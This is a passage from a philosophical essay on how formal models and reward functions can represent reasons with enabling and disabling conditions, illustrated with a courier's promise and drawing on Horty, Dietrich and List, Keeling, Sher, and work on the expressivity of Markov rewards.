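$$\delta_4: \text{no one else can deliver} \rightarrow \delta_2 < \delta_1 \qquad\qquad \delta_5: \text{another courier is free} \rightarrow \delta_1 < \delta_2$$

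A proper scenario must now pass the earlier test under the ranking that its own rules produce. If no one else can deliver, the only proper scenario consists of the promise rule and $\delta_4$, so the courier should go. If a colleague is free, it consists of the birthday rule and $\delta_5$, so he should stay at home. Each fact about his colleagues changes which reason takes priority without itself being a reason to deliver or stay, as a modifier should.

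If two rules for ranking reasons conflict, a further rule can rank those rules. Say the firm's handbook puts family first and today's dispatcher puts promises first. A rule that the dispatcher outranks the handbook resolves the conflict. Without such a rule, there are two proper scenarios, one for each action. Horty describes several responses, including accepting both duties as real and accepting only what follows in every proper scenario. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a learning agent built on this logic. The agent picks one of the scenarios at random.

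Priorities contain less information than weights, and this changes some verdicts. In the earlier example with numbers, the promise and the recipient's pleasure together outweighed a reason to stay at home that was stronger than either. In a default theory with the same order of strength, the reason to stay at home defeats each of the others separately, and the courier stays. To get the opposite verdict, the firm would have to write another rule for the combination of promise and pleased recipient, and rank it above the reason to stay at home. Nair and Horty list the way reasons accumulate among the issues that existing systems handle inadequately or not at all. Some reasons, such as the forecast and the rain, plainly can't be added together, so it may be right not to build addition into the logic, but then someone has to decide which combinations deserve a rule.

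*Reasons as Defaults* applies the same account to Dancy's argument from holism to particularism. A default theory is an example of the combination of holism and general principles that McKeever and Ridge defend, because its rules stay the same even though the promise is a reason given some facts and not others.

### What matters, and how much

Economists usually model choice without mentioning reasons. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes the classical approach, in which a person has one ranking of the options and in every context chooses the highest-ranked option available. Dietrich and List replace this with a ranking of properties. In their model, a person notices some properties of the options, ignores the rest, and chooses the option whose noticed properties they rank highest.

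In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2014), Dietrich and List call the properties a person cares about "motivationally salient" and call the ranking of sets of properties the "fundamental preference relation". Let $P(x,K)$ be the properties that option $x$ has in context $K$, let $M(K)$ be the salient properties in that context, and let $\geq$ be the fundamental relation. The idea is then that a person likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ in context $K$ when

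$$P(x,K) \cap M(K) \;\geq\; P(y,K) \cap M(K)$$

The symbol $\cap$ picks out the properties that appear in both sets. The relation $\geq$ stays the same in every context.

Context can affect a choice in two ways. It can change which properties are salient, as in framing effects. For example, a shopper may think about fat when mince is labelled "25% fat" but not when it is labelled "75% lean". The salient properties can also refer to the context themselves. Dietrich and List give the example of whether an option conforms to a social norm that holds in that context. A guest may always care about being polite, but taking the last biscuit is less polite than taking one from a full plate.

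These are claims about what motivates people. To apply the framework to normative reasons, we have to read "salient" as "relevant to what the courier ought to do", whether or not he notices it. This changes the subject, though perhaps in a natural way. In *Reasons, rationality, and choice*, List highlights *What matters and how it matters*, a later paper with Dietrich that represents moral theories in terms of choice.

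On this reading, delivering has the property of keeping a promise, and staying at home has the property of being there for the birthday. Let the fundamental relation put keeping a promise above attending the birthday, and attending the birthday above having no relevant property at all. We can then represent the lie in either of two ways:

1. What matters changes. With an honest sender, both properties are salient and the courier should deliver. After a lie, "keeps a promise" is no longer salient, so delivering has no relevant property and he should stay.
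2. The property refers to the context. What always matters is "keeps a promise to an honest sender". Delivering has this property if the sender was honest and lacks it if the sender lied, so the verdicts are the same.

The first version resembles Dancy's account, in which the promise remains the favourer and the lie disables it. The second resembles the atomist's account, in which honesty is part of the reason itself. With one parcel, no one could tell the two versions apart by observing the courier's behaviour.

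The two versions differ when the van holds two parcels. Suppose Ann told the truth about her parcel, Bob lied about his, and the courier has time for only one delivery. If salience is fixed for the whole context, "keeps a promise" matters for both deliveries or for neither. The first version therefore needs a separate property for each promise. The second doesn't, because Ann's delivery keeps a promise to an honest sender and Bob's doesn't. Horty's theory similarly needs a separate instance of the promise rule for each sender, so that Bob's lie excludes only the instance that applies to him. This is an advantage for the atomist, at least in how conditions are written down.

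Since the fundamental relation ranks whole sets of properties, it can also represent conditions and modifiers without any change in what is salient. Honesty works as an enabler if honesty alone and a promise alone each rank no higher than having no relevant property, but the two together rank above the birthday. Similarly, "no one else can deliver" can raise a set that contains the promise even though it has no value alone. But ten properties that may each be present or absent make 1,024 sets, and without some regularity such as addition, someone must decide where each set ranks.

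### Adjusting trust in an ethical theory

The default rules and the fundamental relation represent reasons within one moral outlook. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, start from disagreement between outlooks. They consider a procedure in which developers collect people's ethical judgments about simulated dilemmas, infer a reward function from each person's answers, and combine these functions into one for the AI system. They worry that people make these judgments without knowing the details of the situation in which the system will act.

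In their model, each ethical theory $t$ gives every action $a$ a score $t(a)$, and has a credence $c(t)$, which stands for the share of people who support the theory. A contextual feature is a number $g(a,t)$ above 0 and at most 1 that reflects how well suited theory $t$ is to judging action $a$ in the circumstances. One of their two methods multiplies the credence by all the features:

$$c_a(t) = \alpha \, g_1(a,t) \, g_2(a,t) \cdots g_m(a,t) \, c(t)$$

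The constant $\alpha$ rescales the results for each action so that they sum to 1. The other method takes the smallest of the features and the original credence, and rescales in the same way. With either method, a theory's credence can differ depending on which action is being judged. The agent then averages each action's scores, weighted by these credences, and chooses the action with the highest average.

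The main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room holds an unconscious patient who will otherwise die. Under utilitarianism, where actions are judged by their effects on overall well-being, saving the left room scores 1 and saving the right room scores 0. Under a deontological theory, where actions are judged by rules, the robot must fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, so the left room scores 0 and the right room scores 3. The credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the deontological theory.

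The case for insulin depends on a forecast about the blockade, which a small robot with little time can't make reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a feature of 0.1 for the left room and leave every other feature at 1. Under the smallest-number method, the left room's credences become 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the other theory, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. The left room then averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The right room's credences are unchanged, so it averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The robot saves the patient because the right room has the higher average.

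In this example, though, context doesn't change the decision. With the original credences, the left room would average 0.6 and the right room 1.2, so the robot would save the patient anyway. If deontology scored the right room 1 instead of 3, the adjustment would change the decision. The robot would go left by 0.6 to 0.4 before the adjustment, and right by 0.4 to 0.2 after it.

### When every theory loses

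A second version of the robot case, with a much stranger outcome, replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism, in which agents follow rules where they have them and calculate consequences where they don't. Under this theory, the robot has a rule about saving the patient but must calculate the value of the insulin. It is now so short of computing power that all its calculations are unreliable, and only the rule is reliable.

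| | Left room: score | Left room: adjusted credence | Right room: score | Right room: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does. The violation is due entirely to the adjustment, because with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms, the left room would score 2.2 and the right room 1.2.

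The reversal is possible because the credences can differ between actions. If the credences are the same for both rooms, the left room's average is always 1 higher, since each theory scores it one point higher. With separate credences, the left room's average can be between 1 and 4 and the right room's between 0 and 3. These ranges overlap, so some choice of features puts the right room ahead. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under both of their methods whenever one theory's score for the less favoured action exceeds another theory's score for the favoured one.

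They argue that the result is a form of Simpson's paradox and not a defect. The standard illustration is a study of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. As they retell it, each department admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, but the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men, because more women applied to the most selective departments. In the robot case, the theories correspond to the departments, the rooms to men and women, and the credences to the share of applicants in each department. The right room wins because most of its credence goes to the theory that gives high scores.

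The analogy explains the arithmetic but is less convincing as a defence. The shares of applicants at Berkeley are facts, whereas the robot's credences depend on how its designers chose to handle unreliable calculations. Both theories' scores for the left room are unreliable, with features of 0.1 each, but rescaling cancels the two equal reductions, so the left room is not penalised. The right room gains because act utilitarianism, which gives it 0, loses most of its influence there. The robot may still be doing the right thing, since the insulin's score of 4 depends on a guess about the blockade, but lowering that 4 would reflect this more directly. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in either way, or that agents ought to.

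The courier's case shows something else the model leaves out. Suppose a theory about promises and a theory about well-being each have a credence of 0.5. Under the promise theory, delivering scores 3 and staying home scores 0. Under the well-being theory, delivering scores 0 and staying home scores 1. If the sender is honest, delivering averages 1.5 and staying home averages 0.5, so the courier delivers. If the sender lied, and the lie gives the promise theory a feature of 0.01 for delivering, the theory's credence for that action falls to about 0.01. Delivering then averages about 0.03, and the courier stays home. But if delivering had scored 300 under the promise theory, it would average about 3, and he would still deliver despite the lie.

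Szabo and Modgil rule out a feature of exactly 0 because they don't want context to invalidate a theory completely. That is sensible for a theory, but a lie can completely cancel a promise without casting doubt on the theory that promises matter. The lie fits most naturally inside the promise theory, which would then give delivery a score of 0. The paper doesn't explain how a theory arrives at its scores, and Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that treating theories as bare scores or rankings leaves out the reasons behind them.

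### What someone has to list beforehand

The differences between the models are easiest to see by role.

| Role | Horty | Dietrich and List | Szabo and Modgil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabler | A rule that excludes another rule | A property stops being relevant, or no longer applies | Only approximately, with a feature close to 0 |
| Enabler | A fact that lifts a standing exclusion | A property that counts for nothing alone but makes another count | Only approximately, with a feature that is close to 0 unless the condition holds |
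| Modifier | A rule that changes the ranking of other rules | A property that moves a set up or down the ranking | A feature between 0 and 1 |

Horty's model separates the roles most clearly and preserves the courier's explanation, because "he promised" remains the premise of the rule. Szabo and Modgil's model handles degrees best, which fits Schroeder's suspicion that many supposed disablers only weaken a reason. But its credences for each action must sum to 1, so weakening one theory's influence strengthens the others'.

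Now suppose that the sender told the truth but threatened the courier into promising, and that nobody anticipated this case. In the default theory, no rule mentions threats, so the promise rule binds and the courier should deliver. A broader rule that excludes any promise obtained wrongfully would cover the case only if the courier recognised the threat as wrongful. In Dietrich and List's framework, the result depends on how finely someone has divided the contexts. If the only distinction is between senders who lied and senders who didn't, the threatening sender is grouped with those who didn't.

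Novelty, one of the contextual factors Szabo and Modgil list, might help. Their list, which they don't claim is complete, also includes limited resources, uncertainty about consequences, and whether an action goes beyond duty. A rule against vehicles in a park was not written with ambulances in mind, so confidence in the rule should fall when an ambulance has to reach an injured person there. A system that could detect novelty would trust its rules less in an unfamiliar case without needing a list of every exception. But Szabo and Modgil give no method for measuring novelty, and if the firm's records contain only a name, an address and a signature, a promise made under threat will look like any other.

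## Can one reward function represent a reason with conditions in a single decision?

Suppose now that the firm's records contain everything relevant and that the courier has one decision to make, whether to deliver the parcel or stay at home. Whether a reward function can represent the promise and its condition is then a matter of arithmetic. (Sequences of decisions and scores learned from people's comparisons bring further difficulties.)

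Let $P$ be 1 if the courier promised to deliver and 0 if he didn't. Let $F$ be 1 if the sender was honest and 0 if the sender lied. Delivering is worth 1 if $P$ and $F$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Staying home is worth 0.5, so the courier should deliver only if he made a promise to an honest sender.

### Why separate weights fail

The simplest reward for delivering would give the promise one weight, give honesty another, and add them to a constant:

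$$r = c + aP + bF$$

If there was no promise and the sender lied, $r$ equals $c$, so $c$ must be 0. If there was a promise and the sender lied, $r$ equals $c + a$, so $a$ must also be 0. If there was no promise and the sender was honest, $r$ equals $c + b$, so $b$ must be 0 too. But then $r$ is also 0 for a promise to an honest sender, where it should be 1. The sum fails because the promise adds the same amount, $a$, whether or not the sender lied, when it should add 1 if the sender was honest and nothing if the sender lied.

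Multiplying the two solves the problem:

$$r = PF$$

Products can also express other roles. If a free colleague weakens the promise by 60%, the designer can multiply by 0.4 whenever a colleague is free. For a flipper, which reverses the reason, the designer can multiply by −1. $F$ can also take values between 0 and 1, so it might be 0.7 when the sender forgot to mention the parcel's weight. This allows the gradual weakening that Schroeder's argument suggests. So a designer who knows the conditions can write a reward function that gives the right value in every case.

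It is less clear whether the formula also describes the reason correctly. Brown (2014), in *The composition of reasons*, argues that reasons combine as parts of a larger reason, whose weight is their combined weight. On that view, $PF$ puts a weight of 1 on the combination of promise and honesty. Dancy would object that honesty is no part of what favours delivering. The formula can't settle this disagreement, because it stays the same if we swap $P$ and $F$, so nothing in it marks the promise as the favourer and honesty as the enabler.

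### A sum that gets the choices right

Someone who looks only at the courier's choices may not notice that a reward has the wrong structure. If delivering is worth $PF$ and staying at home is worth 0.5, delivering is better by $PF - 0.5$. Another reward could replace this difference with the sum $P + F - 1.5$, with the courier delivering whenever the result is positive.

| Promise? | Sender | Correct advantage of delivering, $PF - 0.5$ | Additive score, $P + F - 1.5$ |
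|---|---|---|---|
| No | Lied | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Yes | Lied | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| No | Honest | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Yes | Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The courier makes the right choice in all four cases with either formula, and the sizes also agree in three of them. But under the additive formula, a promise to a liar still raises the score for delivering by 1.

The error doesn't show in the courier's choices in the original four cases, but it does when another reason is added. Suppose the recipient would be delighted to get the parcel, and this adds 1 to the value of delivering. If the sender lied, the correct advantage is then 0.5 whether or not the courier promised, so he should go for the recipient's sake. With the additive score, he goes if he promised (0.5) and stays at home if he didn't (−0.5), so his choice depends on a promise that should count for nothing.

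Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, studies similar sums as a theory of reasons rather than reward. On the additive theory, you ought to do something exactly when the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. Keeling points out that if each fact counts as 1 or 0 and the sum has no constant term, no weights give the right choices when you ought to act only if two facts both hold. Neither fact is enough alone, so neither weight can be above 0, and then their sum can't be above 0 either.

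A constant such as −1.5 corrects the choices, but Keeling objects that it is "one reason too many". The constant counts against the action even though it doesn't correspond to anything people weigh when they deliberate. In the courier's score, 0.5 of the 1.5 is the value of an evening at home, and the remaining 1 corresponds to nothing in his situation.

The constant may also have to change with the context. In one of Keeling's examples, a court asks a witness to affirm that she saw two defendants enter a bank, which she should do only if she saw both. If the court asks whether she saw either of them, she should say yes if she saw at least one. The same two facts matter for both questions, but a sum with weights of 1 needs a constant of −1.5 for the first and something like −0.5 for the second. The designer has then put the effect of the context into the constant.

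Some patterns can't be represented with any constant. Keeling imagines a bomb with a switch in London and a switch in Chicago, which explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains who don't know of each other each plan to flip one. We should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. With weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $c$, the scores for the two cases with one successful villain are $a + c$ and $b + c$, and both must be positive. The scores for no villain and for two villains are $c$ and $a + b + c$, and neither may be positive. This is impossible because both pairs of scores add up to $a + b + 2c$, which would have to be positive for the first pair but not for the second. As Keeling notes, the problem is well known in machine learning.

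Defenders of addition can reply that the reason to panic is the coming explosion, and that the villains' positions matter only because they cause it. An atomist can similarly say that the courier's basic reason is that he has a binding promise. Keeling thinks this reply works for the bomb case but doesn't solve the general problem, partly because actions that require two facts together are so common. For example, you should believe a stranger in a pub is the secret agent you came to meet only if she has both the grey trenchcoat and the badge you were told to look for.

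### How the context can cancel out

In both of the courier's formulas, the promise and the sender's honesty affect the value of delivering but not the value of staying at home. A designer might instead score the situation and the action separately and add the results. If $x$ is the context and $y$ is the action or answer, the score is then

$$r(x,y) = f(x) + g(y)$$

To choose between two answers in the same context, we subtract one score from the other:

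$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = f(x) + g(y_1) - f(x) - g(y_2) = g(y_1) - g(y_2)$$

The context cancels out, so however much detail $f$ contains about promises and lies, the courier delivers in all four cases or in none (unless the two actions tie). Such a score is context-free, meaning it ranks the available actions the same way in every context.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance of preferring one answer to another is also the same in every context, because it depends only on the difference in scores. The reverse holds too. Suppose the difference between any two answers' scores never changes with the context. Choose any answer $y_0$ as a reference and write

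$$r(x,y) = r(x,y_0) + [\,r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\,]$$

The first term depends only on the context and the bracket depends only on the answer, so the score has the form $f(x) + g(y)$.

A score can be context-free without having this form. If $f$ is always positive, then $f(x)g(y)$ also gives the same ranking for every $x$, although the strength of the preference varies. For example, doubling $f$ can raise the chance that people choose the better answer from 73% to 88%.

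Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes a view, taken from discussions of Kant, on which it is better that a virtuous person be happy than unhappy, but better that a vicious person be unhappy. Suppose we must decide whether to give someone a benefit that would make them happy. If we add one number for the person's character and another for their happiness, we have to favour the benefit for both the virtuous and the vicious person or for neither. To represent this view, the reward function must not only receive the person's character as an input but also let it change how much their happiness is worth.

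### The additive fallacy

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a similar assumption in moral philosophy. He targeted a style of argument that James Rachels had used about euthanasia. Rachels describes two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by while he dies. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

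According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan replies that the argument relies on a hidden premise that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That premise would follow if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor, a view Kagan calls the Additive Assumption.

The courier's promise is a counterexample to the hidden premise. If two couriers' senders lied and only one courier made a promise, neither has any reason to deliver, so an argument like Rachels's would show that promises don't matter. But if the senders were honest, the promise settles what each courier should do. Kagan makes a similar argument about killing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In another pair of cases, killing could seem far worse than letting die, so if one pair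 were enough to settle the question, killing would be both worse than letting die and no worse. Kagan also asks why the factors should be added and not multiplied, and the courier's promise requires multiplication.

Kagan was writing about moral arguments, but extending his point to reward functions affects how to test them. Suppose a tester adds a promise to a prompt and the score doesn't change. The reward function may ignore promises, or the prompt may contain a lie that makes this promise irrelevant. The tester has to try the same change with an honest sender before drawing a conclusion.

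### Weights that change with what you know

Someone who wants to keep the idea of weighing can respond by letting the weights vary. Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, builds a formal model that connects the weights of reasons with expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains the idea as measuring a reason by how much more desirable the action would become if you learned of it. For a fact $R$, an action $A$ and an alternative $B$, the weight is

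$$w(R, A \text{ vs } B) = EV(A \text{ vs } B \mid R) - EV(A \text{ vs } B)$$

Here $EV(A \text{ vs } B)$ is the expected value of $A$ minus that of $B$, and the vertical bar means "given that $R$ is true".

A lottery example shows why we need the alternative $B$. If you learn that you will win the lottery, the expected value of getting a coffee goes up, because you will then have both the coffee and the money. But winning is no reason to get a coffee. You will have the money whether you go for coffee or stay in your office, so its value cancels when we compare the two, just as $f(x)$ did.

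Now suppose the courier has forgotten whether he made a promise and hasn't checked whether the sender is honest. He assigns a probability of 0.5 to having promised and 0.9 to the sender being honest, and he treats the two as independent. The expected value of delivering is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The value of his evening at home, 0.5, doesn't affect the weights, because we subtract it both before and after he learns anything.

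| What he already knows | What he learns | Expected value of delivering | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He promised | 0.45 to 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Nothing | The sender was honest | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | The sender lied | 0.45 to 0 | −0.45 |
| The sender lied | He promised | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| The sender was honest | He promised | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| He promised | The sender was honest | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 |

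The promise is a reason to deliver, but not once the courier knows that the sender lied. The weights still add up if we measure each one given what he already knows. Learning of the promise and then of the sender's honesty gives 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the opposite order gives 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Sher proves that the weights of two reasons add if learning one doesn't affect the weight of the other. When it does, as here, the weights combine step by step in a way that resembles the chain rule of probability.

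This is a good answer to the charge that weighing can't handle conditions, but it preserves the roles Dancy distinguishes less well. Honesty gets a weight of 0.05 in favour of delivering, whereas Dancy thinks an enabler doesn't favour the action at all. The lie becomes a reason against delivering, as strong as the promise is in favour, but on Dancy's account it only stops the promise from being a reason to deliver.

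Honesty's weight of 0.05 is small only because the courier expected honesty. Suppose instead that most senders lie, and the probability of honesty is 0.1. The expected value of delivering starts at 0.05. Learning only of the promise raises it to 0.1, while learning only that the sender was honest raises it to 0.5. The promise now weighs 0.05 and honesty 0.45, so the weights have swapped even though the value of delivering in each of the four cases is unchanged. Sher's weights depend on how unexpected each fact is. That fits Finlay's account of how people talk about reasons, but it doesn't help to identify which fact favours the action.

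Schwarz also objects that if the courier remembers his promise, he already gives it a probability of 1, so learning of it changes nothing and its weight is 0. Sher avoids this result by using "deliberative" probabilities, which Schwarz takes to be the probabilities left when we set aside our information about the world. But only improbable facts can have large weights in the model. The wrongness of murder is a strong reason against it, so the deliberative probability that murder is wrong must be close to zero, as Sher accepts. Schwarz sees no reason why someone who sets aside what they know should be almost certain that murder is fine.

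Schwarz tentatively suggests another measure, in a somewhat different framework, that compares the case where the fact is true with the case where it is false. If we adapt this measure to the courier's choice and keep the original probabilities, the promise has a weight of 0.9 and honesty has a weight of 0.5. The promise no longer loses its weight when the courier remembers it, but honesty now counts for more than half as much as the promise, so Dancy's complaint is harder to dismiss.

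### Can a reward function fit anything?

A designer who is free to choose the features can still get the right values by addition if they treat "a promise to an honest sender" as a single feature with a weight of 1. In another post, Schwarz defends this kind of redescription. If happiness seems good for the virtuous and bad for the vicious, he suggests that what we value is people getting what they deserve. He regards additivity as a constraint on how we describe our values rather than a claim that examples could refute. Atomists do a similar kind of redescription when they put the conditions inside the reason.

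Brown's 2020 paper shows that such a constraint is easy to satisfy. Given any values for a set of complete cases, he can find parts whose values add up to them. His basic parts are propositions that each rule out exactly one case. For the courier, we assign 1/3 to each proposition that rules out one of the three worthless cases, and −2/3 to the proposition that rules out a promise to an honest sender. If there was such a promise, the three true propositions are worth 1/3 each, for a total of 1. In any other case, two of the true propositions are worth 1/3 each and the third is worth −2/3, for a total of 0.

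The sums are correct, but it would be absurd to tell the courier that a third of the value of delivering comes from the fact that "he made no promise and the sender lied" is false. Brown expects the objection that this is cheating, because the parts are supposed to explain the value of the whole. He replies that he claims only that the numbers match, and that he finds the explanatory version of additivity implausible anyway.

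This problem has an even simpler version for reward functions. Any behaviour maximises a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the system does in each context and 0 to everything else. A courier who delivers only when the sender's surname has an even number of letters would be acting optimally under such a function. So the fact that some reward function fits a courier's behaviour in single decisions is no evidence that he responds to reasons.

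Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about consequentialising, which means restating a moral theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Some theories seem to resist this. For example, a theory might forbid you to break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs, although one broken promise seems a better outcome than two. But we can count who broke the promise as part of the outcome, and rank "I broke my promise" below "two other people broke theirs". The ranking then differs from person to person, and anyone who follows the theory brings about the best outcome on their own ranking. Critics reply that a ranking built to match a theory's verdicts can't explain why those verdicts are right. That may not matter to a designer who only needs the verdicts, but the ranking doesn't help the designer decide which verdicts to aim for.

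John Broome discussed the same difficulty for rational preference in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences appear to be circular. Maurice can deny this by treating staying at home when he could have gone to Rome as a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. But if every such distinction is allowed, no one's preferences are ever circular, and the rule against circular preferences forbids nothing.

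Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. We can apply this test to the courier, although Broome wasn't discussing rewards. A lie about the contents could justify preferring one delivery to another, but the number of letters in a surname could not. The test therefore rules out the absurd reward, but to apply it, the designer must already have judged what counts as a reason.

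Some claims about rewards are not trivial even without Broome's test. If the designer fixes the features in advance, new combinations of facts can show that the reward function is wrong, as the recipient's delight did for $P + F - 1.5$. The triviality objection therefore defeats the claim that some reward function fits these choices, but it is much weaker against the claim that a particular reward function will still be right when another reason appears.

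### Several kinds of reason in one number

A reward can be right in every case and still leave out information about the reasons. Suppose the sender was honest but the roads are icy, and the danger takes 1 off the value of delivering, leaving 1 − 1 = 0. If the roads are clear but the sender lied, delivering is also worth 0. Staying at home is worth 0.5 in both cases, so the courier should stay. The rewards are identical, even though he owes an apology only to the honest sender.

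Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that it may be more natural to treat a reward as a measure of how good an action is than as a reason. But they find it strange that an action could then be good in only one respect. Smoking a cigarette gives you pleasure but damages your health, while going for a run is uncomfortable but improves it. A reward function could correctly give the run a higher number than the cigarette, but it would not record that the cigarette had anything in its favour. The number is therefore a poor justification and a poor guide for other people.

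The same loss makes it hard to say what a system has learned. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a version of *Pac-Man* by Noothigattu and colleagues, in which the player learns from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts. The learned reward combines the ordinary aims of the game with a strong penalty for eating ghosts. The player does avoid eating them, but Knoks and Slavkovik argue that because the reward mixes moral and non-moral aims, there is no separate moral standard by which to call the player's behaviour moral.

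Scoring each option with a single number may sometimes give the wrong verdict too. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", so that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Suppose you have tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither seems tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie but wouldn't make it tastier than the sorbet. No pair of scores for the sorbet and the plain pie can represent this. If they get the same score, the pie with cream must score higher, and a system that maximises the score will reject the sorbet, even though it is a reasonable choice. Chang argues that you aren't merely unsure which dessert tastes better, because you have tried both and are the authority on what tastes good to you.

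Using several rewards avoids some of these losses. Knoks and Slavkovik are more favourable to a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has a separate reward function for each value, because this leaves room for different kinds of moral reason. But the system ranks the values in a fixed order and does as well as it can by each one before turning to the next. The values therefore have the same relative importance in every situation, which Knoks and Slavkovik point out most philosophers would reject. The drowning child's welfare matters more than the dinner promise, but in another situation a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

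If the courier's system put promises first, he would drive past the drowning child to deliver a parcel. If it put welfare first, he would break any promise to make someone slightly more comfortable. Such a system can handle the sender's lie, because the reward for keeping promises can itself be $PF$. A condition like "no one else can deliver" is harder to include, since it affects how much the promise matters compared with other values. Including it would require the order of the values to depend on the facts, as the priorities do in Horty's default logic.

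## Which conditions can a reward function not express over a sequence of decisions?

So far the courier has faced a single decision, with every relevant fact recorded in the state. Over weeks of work, the condition that makes his promise a reason may lie in the past, depend on what he could have done but didn't, or be something he brought about himself. Designers usually enlarge the state to record the missing condition, as with the delivery robot whose states separated honest promises from dishonest ones. This sometimes requires only one extra state and sometimes a map of the whole environment, and in some cases it doesn't help.

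### What happened earlier

Suppose the firm supplies tea to two rival shops and has promised each that the other will get a different kind. Every day the courier visits the first shop and then the second, and leaves either Assam or Darjeeling at each. The state records only which shop he is at. The rewards at the first shop are $a_1$ for Assam and $d_1$ for Darjeeling, and those at the second are $a_2$ and $d_2$.

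| First shop | Second shop | Promise | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assam | Darjeeling | Kept | $a_1 + d_2$ |
| Darjeeling | Assam | Kept | $d_1 + a_2$ |
| Assam | Assam | Broken | $a_1 + a_2$ |
| Darjeeling | Darjeeling | Broken | $d_1 + d_2$ |

The two totals for keeping the promise add up to $a_1 + a_2 + d_1 + d_2$, and so do the two totals for breaking it. The two ways of keeping the promise therefore can't both earn more than the two ways of breaking it. Adding rewards fails in Keeling's bomb example for the same arithmetical reason. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both of the second shop's rewards by the same factor.

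This example adapts one by Abel and colleagues (2021), who consider three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, or a similar ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies only if each of them has a higher expected return from the start than every policy outside the set. They prove that, for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the result as if it held in every finite environment. That is too strong, because if the courier served only one shop, a reward could express any set of acceptable choices between the two teas.

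Such tasks don't seem to be rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. They searched for a suitable reward for each set, using a method that finds one whenever it exists. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

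A Markov reward can be enough if the courier needs only one good policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, confirm that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. For the tea, the designer could give 1 for Assam at the first shop and 1 for Darjeeling at the second. The best policy then earns 2 and keeps the promise. But leaving the same tea at both shops earns 1 and breaks the promise, while leaving Darjeeling first and Assam second keeps it and earns 0. A courier who started with that last policy and changed one delivery at a time to earn more would first learn to break his promise. Skalse and Abate have a related reason for wanting the reward to rank all policies correctly, since training in a complex environment often doesn't reach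 the best policy.

In this case, the designer can fix the problem by adding only one state. If the state at the second shop also records which tea the first shop received, the designer can give a reward of 1 for leaving the other tea and 0 for leaving the same one.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe an agent that keeps passing through the same middle state, and two norms that in effect require it to leave on the opposite side from where it entered. Any Markov reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the middle state, which violates the norms half the time. Arnold and colleagues accept that recording the relevant history would solve this, but to obey every conceivable norm, each state would have to contain the agent's entire past. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, and could not apply what it had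 learned in one state to another. Storing only the morally relevant history avoids this, but someone has to decide what is relevant. They argue that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, can't make this decision by itself.

### Remembering a broken promise

A reward machine is one way to store only what matters. It consists of a few memory states and a list of events that move it from one to another, and the reward depends on the memory state as well as on what happens. Abel and colleagues mention reward machines among the approaches that can specify more general tasks than theirs. A machine for one of the courier's promises might look like this:

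| Memory state | Event | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | The courier makes a promise | 0 | Delivery owed |
| Delivery owed | He delivers | 0 | Nothing owed |
| Delivery owed | He learns that the sender lied | 0 | Nothing owed |
| Delivery owed | The deadline passes | −5 | Apology owed |
| Apology owed | He apologises | 0 | Nothing owed |
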